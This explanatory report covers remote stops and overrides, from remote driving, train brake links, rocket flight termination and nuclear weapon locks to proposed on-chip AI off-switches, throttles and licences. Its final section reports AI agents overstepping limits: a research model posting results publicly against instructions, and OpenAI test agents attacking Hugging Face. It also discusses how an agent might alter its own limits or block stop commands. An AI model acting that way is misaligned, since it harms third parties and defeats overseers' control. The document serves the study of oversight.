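An expiring permission prevents harm only if the state the system enters afterwards is safe. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines what happens if a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes hard in its lane. Suppose it and a car behind it are both travelling at 14 metres a second (50 kilometres an hour) and can brake equally hard. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, he needs a gap of at least 21 metres, and in city traffic he often has less. The paper concludes that rear-end collisions are possible with realistic following distances and reaction times, though it offers its own analysis only as a plausibility argument.

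According to Bird & Bird, the German rules require a remotely driven vehicle to enter a minimal-risk state by itself if the radio connection breaks. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr defines this as a standstill at the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on and due regard for traffic. The vehicle needs some automated driving ability to get there. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) proposes that what a vehicle can do when its connection degrades should determine where remote driving is allowed. Under that approach, a vehicle that can only brake in a straight line would probably have to keep off busy roads.

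A driverless taxi can normally carry on without its remote staff, so it need not stop if it loses the link to them. California lets the company decide how the car responds. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, requires a company that tests cars without a driver to monitor the link continuously over a redundant network and to describe what backups the car has if the link fails or degrades.

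### Signatures, nonces and quorums

A remote stop also needs protection against impostors. Before acting on a command, the receiver should check who sent it, whether anyone has altered it and whether it is new.

A digital signature lets the receiver verify who sent a command and that its content has not been altered. The operator has two mathematically linked keys. She keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from each command. The receiver checks the signature with the public key. Because the public key cannot be used to create signatures, a thief who takes the receiver apart learns nothing that would help him forge a command.

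A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows the calculation. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the stop command is the number 4. The operator raises 4 to the power of 7 to get 16,384, divides that by 33, and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The receiver raises 16 to the power of 3 to get 4,096, divides that by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the command. If an attacker changes the command to 5 but keeps the signature, the receiver still gets 4, which doesn't match. Anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from those on today's computers.

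A valid signature does not show when the operator made it. An attacker could record a signed permission on Monday and send it again on Friday, after the operator had decided to stop the machine. To prevent this, the receiver sends the operator a nonce, a number used once, and she signs it together with her command. The receiver accepts only a message containing that nonce, then discards the nonce.

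The exchange requires a two-way link and an extra round trip. An operator with a one-way link can number her commands instead, and the receiver rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. The receiver must store that number through a power failure, or it will accept old messages again.

None of this helps if someone steals the operator's key or threatens her into using it. A quorum rule reduces this risk by requiring signatures from several key holders. Suppose five people hold keys and any three must sign. If a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining each key, independently of the others, his chance of getting at least three is about one in 100,000. If each holder independently has a 90% chance of responding in time, at least three will do so 99% of the time, but all five will do so only 59% of the time. Independence is doubtful, as it was for stop circuits, because five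 colleagues may share a building, a phone network and a boss.

Collecting signatures takes time, and a late stop usually does more harm than a needless one, so a quorum suits restarts and permission renewals better than emergency stops. If a dead-man's switch needs signatures from three of five key holders to keep the machine running, any three can stop it by declining to sign. Signatures could also show that a stop request to a language model is genuine, but the stop would still depend on the model complying.

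### An unprotected brake link

Some American trains have a remote override with no such protection. Railways replaced the caboose, the crew wagon at the back of a freight train, with a small radio device. According to SecurityWeek, this end-of-train device reports its status to a unit in the locomotive and can receive commands to apply the rear brakes. Rear braking makes long trains safer.

In July 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory about the link. According to the latest version, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), the protocol relies on a checksum, a number computed from the message to reveal transmission errors. Unlike a signature, a checksum involves no secret, so it gives no evidence of who sent the message. An attacker could therefore bring a train to a sudden stop or cause its brakes to fail. The weakness affects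 every version of the protocol, including devices from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics. CISA rated its severity at 8.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 7.2 on a newer one.

CISA knew of no attack that had used the weakness and classified it as not exploitable remotely, which presumably means that an attacker would have to be within radio range. The lasting fix is to replace the equipment, and the Association of American Railroads is working on new devices and protocols. Meanwhile, CISA recommends isolating control systems from the internet and from office networks. This is sensible, but the radio link would still not check who is sending a command. Adding a remote stop to a machine also gives other people a way to stop it, and authentication costs much less to add before thousands of devices are in service.

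### Ending a rocket's flight

A rocket that leaves its planned path may threaten a populated area within seconds. Launch sites, known as ranges, have traditionally used flight termination systems to deal with this risk. A safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and can send a radio command that ends the flight, normally by destroying the vehicle.

A command to destroy a rocket in flight must reach it. A dead-man's switch that destroyed the rocket whenever the link was lost would protect people on the ground, but a brief loss of signal could then destroy a healthy rocket. The alternative is to make the command path extremely dependable. The launch rules of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, define that path to include the safety officer's switches, the software, any auxiliary stations, and every transmitter and antenna. They also include the supporting power, communications and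 air conditioning, since overheating can disable a transmitter.

Reliability also means preventing unwanted commands. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a "sneak circuit" analysis of certain components. Engineers had to show that, with every part working properly, no hidden path could produce an unwanted command that would trigger or block the system.

The required reliability of a flight safety system depends on how much harm a failed rocket could cause. FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025) measures this by conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. A foreseeable failure that would injure one person in every 50 cases has a value of 0.02. An operator that relies on ending the flight to meet the safety criteria needs a highly reliable system if the value is above 0.01 in areas outside its control. Between 0.001 and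 0.01, a less reliable system is enough.

After allowing for the delay in sending a command, an officer who can destroy a rocket remotely has only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, an article about a commercial version of a newer system. A rocket travelling at 2,000 metres a second covers 5 kilometres in that time. The article points out that haste can lead an officer to destroy a rocket unnecessarily.

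NASA's Autonomous Flight Termination Unit lets a computer on the rocket decide whether to end the flight. The computer compares the flight with rules people load before launch, and ends it if the rocket breaks them. Mobility Engineering reported that every vehicle launched from a federal range would need such a unit from 2025. The change removes the command link, along with its delay and exposure to jamming and forgery. It also removes the officer, who could have stopped the flight for a reason nobody had written into the rules. That is a reasonable exchange for a rocket, because engineers can define a dangerous path in advance, but it would be a poor one for the database agent.

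### Locks on nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon with a permissive action link stays inert until someone enters the right code, whereas a conventional rocket keeps flying unless a command arrives. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher then at AT&T Labs, calls the device a "cryptographic combination lock" in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). He lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue or pressured American troops among the threats it guards against, but says the original motivation was to keep allies that hosted American weapons from using them without American consent. In June 1962, President Kennedy signed a memorandum whose title, quoted in an email by Karn (1997), was "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO".

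A permissive action link has to stop someone who physically holds the weapon, which is harder than rejecting a forged radio message. The earliest links were little more than locks in the weapon's control and firing systems. Later designs encrypted information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, so a thief who removed the lock would still have to decrypt it. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a link to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". The details remain secret, and Bellovin acknowledges in the abstract of his talk, *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, that some of his account of how the links work is speculation.

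Other overrides can usefully build the authorisation into the function it protects. If a separate switch only interrupts the power, someone with basic tools can wire around it. Bypassing the override is much harder if the machine cannot work without information that only the key holders can supply.

People who must open a lock in a crisis have a reason to choose an easy code if they fear that the code will not be available in time. But a code that everybody knows cannot authenticate anyone. In a well-known story, the launch code for American missiles was once 00000000. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that the story confuses permissive action links with other controls on the use of the weapons, so it is poor evidence against the links themselves.

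### Who is in control, and did it stop?

A remote operator also needs to know what her command has done. A light on her console might mean that she has sent a stop command, that the vehicle has received it, or that the wheels have stopped turning. Only the last confirms that the override worked. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator showed that a valve had received the signal to close. Operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and letting cooling water escape. A remote stop display should therefore show a measurement, such as wheel speed, and how old it is, because a speed of zero from ten seconds ago is weak evidence that the vehicle is stopped now.

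Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in one mode but it is in another. A remote driver might release the controls because she thinks the car has resumed driving itself, when it is still waiting for her input. A firefighter might walk in front of a stationary taxi without knowing that its software could move it. The California DMV requires a cabin indicator that shows when the automated system is engaged. Companies must also publish instructions for emergency crews on how to recognise autonomous mode, switch it off and confirm that it is off.

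The same rules distinguish two kinds of remote staff. A remote driver steers, brakes, accelerates or changes gear in real time, while a remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal. The assistant can also tell the car to fall back to a minimal-risk condition, but cannot drive it. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and immobilise it there, with no autonomous functions running. The operator can therefore stop the car without finding a parking space, though a car stopped in a lane may be hit from behind. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the requirements for remote staff to cars in regular service.

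Neither kind of operator has final authority in every situation. During a traffic stop in California, remote staff must obey the police officer and may not move the vehicle unless the officer tells them to. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for a permit to test driverless cars and other light vehicles have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and, when officials declare an area off limits, direct their fleets to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

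In Germany, a remote driver is legally the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are supposed to control it, so they remain responsible even if their attention lapses. The Federal Ministry of Transport requires remote drivers to be in Germany and to have training in latency and in taking over and returning control. Passengers have their own emergency stop switch, which they can use if the remote driver misses something.

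### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), cellular networks. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped and blocked traffic. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to the congestion.

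A request for confirmation works like a dead-man's switch at a single junction, because the car waits until permission arrives. This is cautious, but it depends on having enough people to answer. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) mentions a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If each request takes an operator 30 seconds, the team can answer 140 a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and a car that joins it after ten minutes waits more than four minutes. Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day can therefore quickly become inadequate when one event affects the whole fleet, and the same event may damage the command link.

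Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park so it could return the cars to their depots in waves. This is a rare public example of a company using a remote override on a whole fleet, which was harder than stopping one car. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car separately has no obvious way to work out which cars those are.

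Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. That should reduce requests in the next blackout, but an earthquake could damage roads and networks at the same time. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

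## Off-switches and throttles built into AI chips

Unlike a taxi company, the owner of an AI chip may want stop commands to fail, for example if smugglers brought the chip into a country that the seller was not allowed to supply. The chip may also be running an agent that its operators no longer trust. Some researchers therefore propose building the receiver and the actuator into the chip itself. Some of their designs stop the chip, while others only slow it down.

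### Why the override sits below the software

An agent's harness runs on an operating system, which depends on firmware, the low-level programs stored on the hardware, and the firmware runs on circuits. Whoever controls one layer can usually change the layers above it. The retailer's database agent might have administrator rights on its server because it needs them to move files. If the limit of 100 deletions a minute is a setting on that server, those rights also let the agent change the limit, but they don't let it change the chip's circuits.

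*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), a Princeton University study, compares the assumptions behind different safeguards. Training a model to behave well protects people only if the model complies. Restricting an agent's permissions assumes that someone oversees how it uses those it has, and it needs broad permissions to be useful. A circuit that no program can address requires neither the model's compliance nor that oversight.

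The Princeton study assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even someone holding the chip, and that software has no interface to the controls. The second assumption is harder to meet than it sounds, because the operator's command has to reach the controls. If it travels through the server's ordinary management software, an agent that controls the server could block it, even if a signature prevents the agent from forging commands.

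The chip's designers and manufacturer also have to be trustworthy, since a flaw hidden in the design would appear in every copy. Whoever authorises the chip must be independent of the AI, because an AI that could persuade an official to sign a permission would not need to tamper with the hardware.

### A chip full of dead-man's switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) considers a chip that no stop command can reliably reach because it is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. Such a chip has to stop when its permission runs out. Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip, with each block acting as a separate dead-man's switch.

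Each block also does a simple job that the chip needs to work, which Petrie calls essential logic. A block might add numbers, or send packets of data left or right depending on the first digit of their address. The block does this job only while its usage allowance, a number stored inside it, is above zero.

When the chip is switched on, each block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a random nonce, and a controller on the chip collects the nonces and passes them out, probably to the chip's owner. The owner forwards them to an authoriser, which could be a national regulator or a group of countries acting under a treaty. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each nonce, and the owner feeds the licences into the chip. Each block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the block's circuitry. If the signature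 is valid and matches the nonce, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.

Each operation then lowers the allowance by one. If a block performs a billion operations a second, a licence for 86.4 trillion operations lasts for one day of continuous work. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its essential logic, and the chip cannot compute correctly until a new licence arrives.

The block counts operations, so it does not need a clock, which someone might tamper with. But an idle chip keeps its permission for as long as it has power. A chip that works half the time would take two days to use up the licence in the example.

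The nonce is 128 bits long. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years. They would use 36.5 trillion nonces, and the probability that a new nonce matched any of them would be about one in 10²⁵, so an old licence is useless. The chip holds a public key and no secret worth stealing. The controller that carries the messages does not have to be trustworthy, because it could not create a licence, although it could lose one.

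The authoriser still has to choose how long a licence lasts, with the same trade-off as any other permission period. Petrie suggests a period of days, so that a network failure does not immediately stop legitimate work. In a longer outage, staff could send the nonces and licences by satellite or carry them on a storage device.

The owner of a data centre that is deliberately cut off from the internet may object to sending out any data. The nonces for 10,000 blocks total only 160 kilobytes per round, but random numbers look much like encrypted data, so the owner could not easily confirm that nothing else was leaving with them.

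### The area and the odds

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of a security block. Petrie cites a compact version with fewer than 9,000 gates, the elementary circuits that combine binary signals. At four transistors per gate, this makes 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 billion transistors, the sum is:

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005 = 0.5%

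Ansari (2026) doubts in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that 40,000 transistors per block are enough. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting small cryptographic circuits against physical attack takes extra area, power and design work. The objection seems sound, but blocks three times as large would still occupy only 1.5% of the chip. Fitting thousands of them into the layout and testing them is probably a bigger problem than the added area.

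Petrie's design requires an attacker to disable every block, whereas attackers in computer security normally need to find only one gap. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip, and each attempt is independent. With 10,000 blocks, the probability of disabling them all is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000, and the attacker would have to repeat the attack on each chip.

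This result requires that a chip be useless if even a few blocks remain locked. Petrie's introduction states that an attacker would have to get around every block, but his description of the design mentions only a majority. The difference matters because the attacker in the example would leave about ten blocks locked on a typical chip, and if the chip could work without those ten, the attack would almost always succeed. Manufacturers already sell processors with some faulty cores switched off, so designers cannot assume that every part is indispensable. Petrie recommends checking the finished layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path through the chip.

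The attempts may not be independent either. A single cause, such as a mistake in the blocks' shared design or the theft of the authoriser's key, can defeat all the blocks at once. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different signature methods, some would use a stored counter instead of random numbers, and some would use no cryptography.

Redundancy also raises the risk of accidental failure for the legitimate owner, who needs all the blocks to work. If each one had a one-in-a-million chance of locking by mistake during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects the usual methods for testing chip components to control the risk.

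### Licences in firmware

Security blocks would require a new generation of chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a weaker mechanism that a manufacturer might add to existing chips with a firmware update. It is a form of offline licensing, which does not need a live connection between the chip and the authoriser. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such a licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

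In the firmware design, a licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days at 1.4 billion cycles a second. The chip accepts a licence only if it is correctly signed, contains the chip's own identity number and has a higher licence number than any before it. The chip then permanently records the licence number and starts counting down the allowed cycles.

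To enforce licences, the chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, refuse to revert to older firmware that lacks the licence check, and have memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features, but they do not show how much of the protected memory is free. If a chip had room to record only 100 licences over five years, each would have to last about 18 days, and the chip might keep running for that long after the authoriser decided to stop it.

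Petrie estimated that engineers could build a rough firmware version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and that it could be deployed within a year. He estimated two to four years for a hardware version. The firmware version is quicker to build, but each chip relies on one checking mechanism, which someone with the right equipment might defeat physically. He thought this would be hard to do reliably to thousands of chips. The firmware version could also prepare for the hardware one, since both could use the same licences and approval office.

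### Slowing a chip down

An operator who only suspects an agent of misbehaving may hesitate to shut down a chip that other people are using. Ma and Forzani propose controls that would slow the agent without affecting most other work on the chip. The controls act on memory, because a processor cannot compute while it waits for data.

The A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, has a large main memory and a smaller, faster store called the L2 cache, which holds recently used data for the whole chip. Each processing core also has a small shared memory, divided into 32 banks that it can read at the same time. One proposed control closes part of the L2 cache to new data. A second delays each request to the cache, a third limits how often the cache can respond, and a fourth reduces the number of shared-memory banks a core can use at once.

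The effect depends on what the language model is doing. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole prompt at once and reuses the same blocks of numbers many times, so it slows down if the cache is too small to hold them. In the decode phase, it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory delays slow it down directly.

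The researchers tested the controls in AccelSim, a program that simulates a graphics chip cycle by cycle, which they set up to resemble an A100. For their main tests they chose two matrix multiplications, one typical of each phase, from the calculations that three existing language models perform. They then cut each resource in steps to one-eighth of its normal level, or raised the delay to eight times normal:

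| Control at its strongest setting | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Time to settle in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | Not given |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Fewer shared-memory banks | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles |

An 80% loss means a task takes five times as long. Shrinking the cache takes full effect slowly because data already in the closed part stays usable until other data replaces it. Even so, 80,000 cycles on an A100 take only about 57 millionths of a second. The study gives about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error.

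Slowing the chip's internal data network cut prefill speed even more, by 87%, but the researchers rejected it as too blunt. The memory controls slowed six programs unrelated to language models, from fields such as graphics and scientific computing, much less than they slowed the language model, except for one simulation that relied heavily on shared memory. Switching off processing cores slowed nearly everything. Each control would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage cells, and engineers already use similar circuits for other purposes, such as sharing a cache fairly between programs.

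These results come from simulations, and the figures could differ on newer chips. The long-delay control may also slow agents less than the table suggests. It has much less effect on attention, the part of the calculation that uses earlier tokens in the context, than on matrix multiplications. Attention took up little of the total time in the study, which used contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. An agent that has been working for hours may have a context many times longer, and the time spent on attention during decoding grows in proportion to the context. The delay would therefore probably slow such an agent by less than 80%.

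Slowing a model protects against some harms more than others. If text generation limits the database agent's pace, an 80% loss of speed would reduce its deletions from 100 a minute to 20. But a single command that wipes the whole database would take only a few seconds longer to write and would do the same damage.

The study also leaves open who or what decides to slow the chip. It mentions that a detector on the chip could recognise dangerous behaviour, which would require better methods for interpreting models, or that a trusted authority could send a signed command. Checking the command's signature would probably take longer than applying the throttle, but either step would be far quicker than a person working out that something was wrong.

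### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware, from those that could be deployed now to the merely speculative. The ratings, from April 2026, follow published evidence, and where sources disagreed he took the more cautious view. The ones closest to an override are:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main limitation |
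|---|---|---|
| A cloud company cuts off a customer | Deployable now | Does not reach chips the customer owns |
| Licence checks using existing security features | Near-term | Weak against a government with the chip in its hands |
| Licences enforced by purpose-built hardware | Needs research and development | Years of work remain |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Needs research and development | Years to design and to replace older chips |
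| Disabling chips remotely in other countries | Needs research; politically speculative | Governments may refuse to accept it |

Firmware licensing has no rating of its own, but it most resembles the second row. On Ansari's scale, "near-term" means that a technology needs more engineering but no fundamental research, which fits Petrie's estimate of a year.

Cloud access control is the most practical choice where it applies. Providers already suspend accounts and limit how many chips a customer can rent, and large companies own most AI chips. If the retailer's agent runs on rented servers, the cloud company can stop it without any special circuit. Chip licences matter mainly when a customer moves to a provider in a country with looser rules, or when a company has its own data centre and so has no provider to cut it off.

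Embedded switches would arrive much later. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips had them, or five and a half to eight years in all. Growth in computing power would help. Petrie cites a finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If this continued and every new chip had security blocks, chips without them would supply less than 4% of the total four years later. Those older chips would still have as much computing power as all the chips in use when the change began, enough to train and run the models of that time.

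The delay could also make a mandate harder to impose. A few companies, led by TSMC in Taiwan, make nearly all advanced chips, so a handful of governments could in principle require the switches. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, particularly as China invests in its own production.

He also argues against requiring a mechanism that is impossible to defeat. A useful mechanism would make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups. Against governments, it would have to make cheating detectable through traces that inspectors could find, as nuclear inspections aim to do.

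### Objections from chip makers and buyers

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected built-in kill switches as "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argued that they would create single points of failure in chips used for medical scanners, air-traffic radar and much else. It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users distrusted it.

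Some of this applies mainly to secret switches. Petrie's licences would be public, and the owner would handle every one of them. His blocks also avoid a single point of failure on the chip, but the authoriser is still one, because all the chips depend on its keys. A thief with those keys could license any chip. If somebody destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends backups in several locations, different keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum for using them. These measures help, though each backup is also another copy that could be stolen.

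An ordinary failure at the authoriser could be nearly as disruptive. If it could not issue licences for a few days, chips doing legitimate work would begin to stop around the world, much as the San Francisco taxis waited for an overloaded team. Requiring licences only in large data centres would spare the scanners and radar systems, but not the many services that run in those data centres.

Nvidia had commercial reasons for its position too. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote the statement, and that a Chinese regulator had just summoned the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the Chinese authorities suspected that Nvidia's H20 chips contained tracking functions, and Nvidia published its denial in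 English and Chinese. If suspicion alone could cause this much trouble, a real off-switch under American control would probably drive away some foreign buyers.

Ansari regards this as a political problem that engineering cannot solve. A remote off-switch would give the few countries that control chip production, especially the United States, power over everyone else's computing. Several governments could share the authority, but nobody has worked out how in detail. Strict controls can also push a rival country to develop its own chips faster. However, Petrie points out that licences might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules now exclude, which would give the industry a reason to accept licensing.

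### American legislation and the chips on sale

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to becoming law, would locate chips but not disable them. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quoted the original text, which gave the government 180 days to start requiring location checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. The bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against theft and misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

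Early in December 2026, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The package had not yet passed. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

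Nvidia has also moved towards tracking. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but Nvidia has not announced penalties for providers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* described it as a small program on the customer's server that sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service and has no remote switch. Because it runs as software, it also lacks the protection that chip-level designs are meant to provide.

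Manufacturers have previously restricted what their chips can do. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, and Intel's On Demand service sells access to functions already present in its processors. Neither required a regulator's permission for a chip to keep running. Ansari cites an assessment that on-chip controls of the kind Petrie proposes have no working prototype yet.

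Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, wants to go further than the Act. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the tracking requirements. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called those requirements untested and potentially unworkable, and a compulsory licence would impose far more on its members. Foster's party won majorities in both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so his proposal may at least get a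 hearing.

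## Stopping hosted models and software agents

The company that runs a language model can already stop it, whereas off-switches inside chips are still proposals. Most large models are hosted, which means that one company keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers reach the model over the internet. An operator with access to those servers can halt the computation without the model's cooperation. The operator can also put a message in the agent's context telling it to stop, but this works only if the model complies. An on-screen "stop" button may use either method, and users can rarely tell which from the label.

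### Halting the computation

A language model does nothing between requests. Each token of its answer requires a new calculation by the inference engine, the program that runs the model on the chips. If the engine rejects the next request, the model produces no more text and the agent cannot choose another action.

Anything the agent has already started may keep running. If the retailer's database agent has launched a script that deletes records, the script runs without the model, so the engineer has to stop it separately, along with any helper agents on other machines. She also has to revoke the agent's credentials, which can take time to work. Many services issue a digital pass that is valid for a fixed period, such as an hour, and check only its signature and expiry time when it is used. A one-hour pass issued a minute before the engineer revoked the credentials would still open the database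 for another 59 minutes, unless the service also checks a list of cancelled passes.

A rollback restores the data from a copy saved before the agent began, but it removes whatever other people have added since. If the retailer restores last night's copy at three in the afternoon, it recovers the deleted records but loses the orders placed since that copy was saved.

A halt can also interrupt an agent between two steps that must both be completed. Within one database, designers can group such steps into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But no transaction covers an agent that has charged a customer's card through one company's service and was about to place the order through another's. If the operator instead tells the agent to stop, a cooperative agent can first place the order or refund the card, and can list what it has left undone. An uncooperative agent could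 use the same freedom to continue with whatever the operator wanted to prevent.

### Effects and copies out of reach

Neither mechanism can take back information that has left the operator's systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from the company's internal use of a research model. The model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it posted an improvement to a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

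Copies of the model itself are a bigger problem. The developer of Qwen 3.8 27B has published the model's weights. There are about 27 billion of them, and at two bytes each they take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The developer can take down the download page, and cloud companies can refuse to host the model, but neither step affects a copy on somebody's own computer. Whoever runs that copy is its operator, and only they can shut it down. The developer cannot tell it to stop either, because it has no way to put a message into the model's context.

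### Eight days in July

An override takes as long as somebody needs to notice the problem, decide to intervene and carry out the stop. Engineers can make the last step very short, but the first two may take much longer.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the timing:

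| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raises an alert about new activity inside OpenAI |
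| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved, informs Hugging Face and begins wider containment |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the models in question has stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it had found later |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same sequence for the attack, the disclosure and the discovery.

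Responders took five and a half hours to get from the alert of 19 July to the first stop. That is slow, but the attack had already been over for six days, so an instant switch would not have helped Hugging Face. The first stop came more than eight days after the attack began, and for nearly all of that time nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement and then took four days to connect it with its own agents.

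The alert of 27 June shows a different failure. The monitoring had worked, and the staff could have ended the test two weeks before the attack, but they judged that they didn't need to. Some suspicious activity is normal in a cybersecurity test, so the right decision was less obvious then than it is now. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

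The last row of the table is about copies of a model. A developer saves many checkpoints, which are versions of the model's weights from different points in training, and staff may be running several of them. After OpenAI staff had reported everything shut down, the company needed six more days to find and stop a little-used checkpoint. A company can halt only the copies it knows about, so it needs an accurate list of them before an emergency.

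### Pausing unless an alert is false

OpenAI has since changed how its staff make these decisions. Automatic monitors examine what models write as they reason and which tools they use, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders can end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

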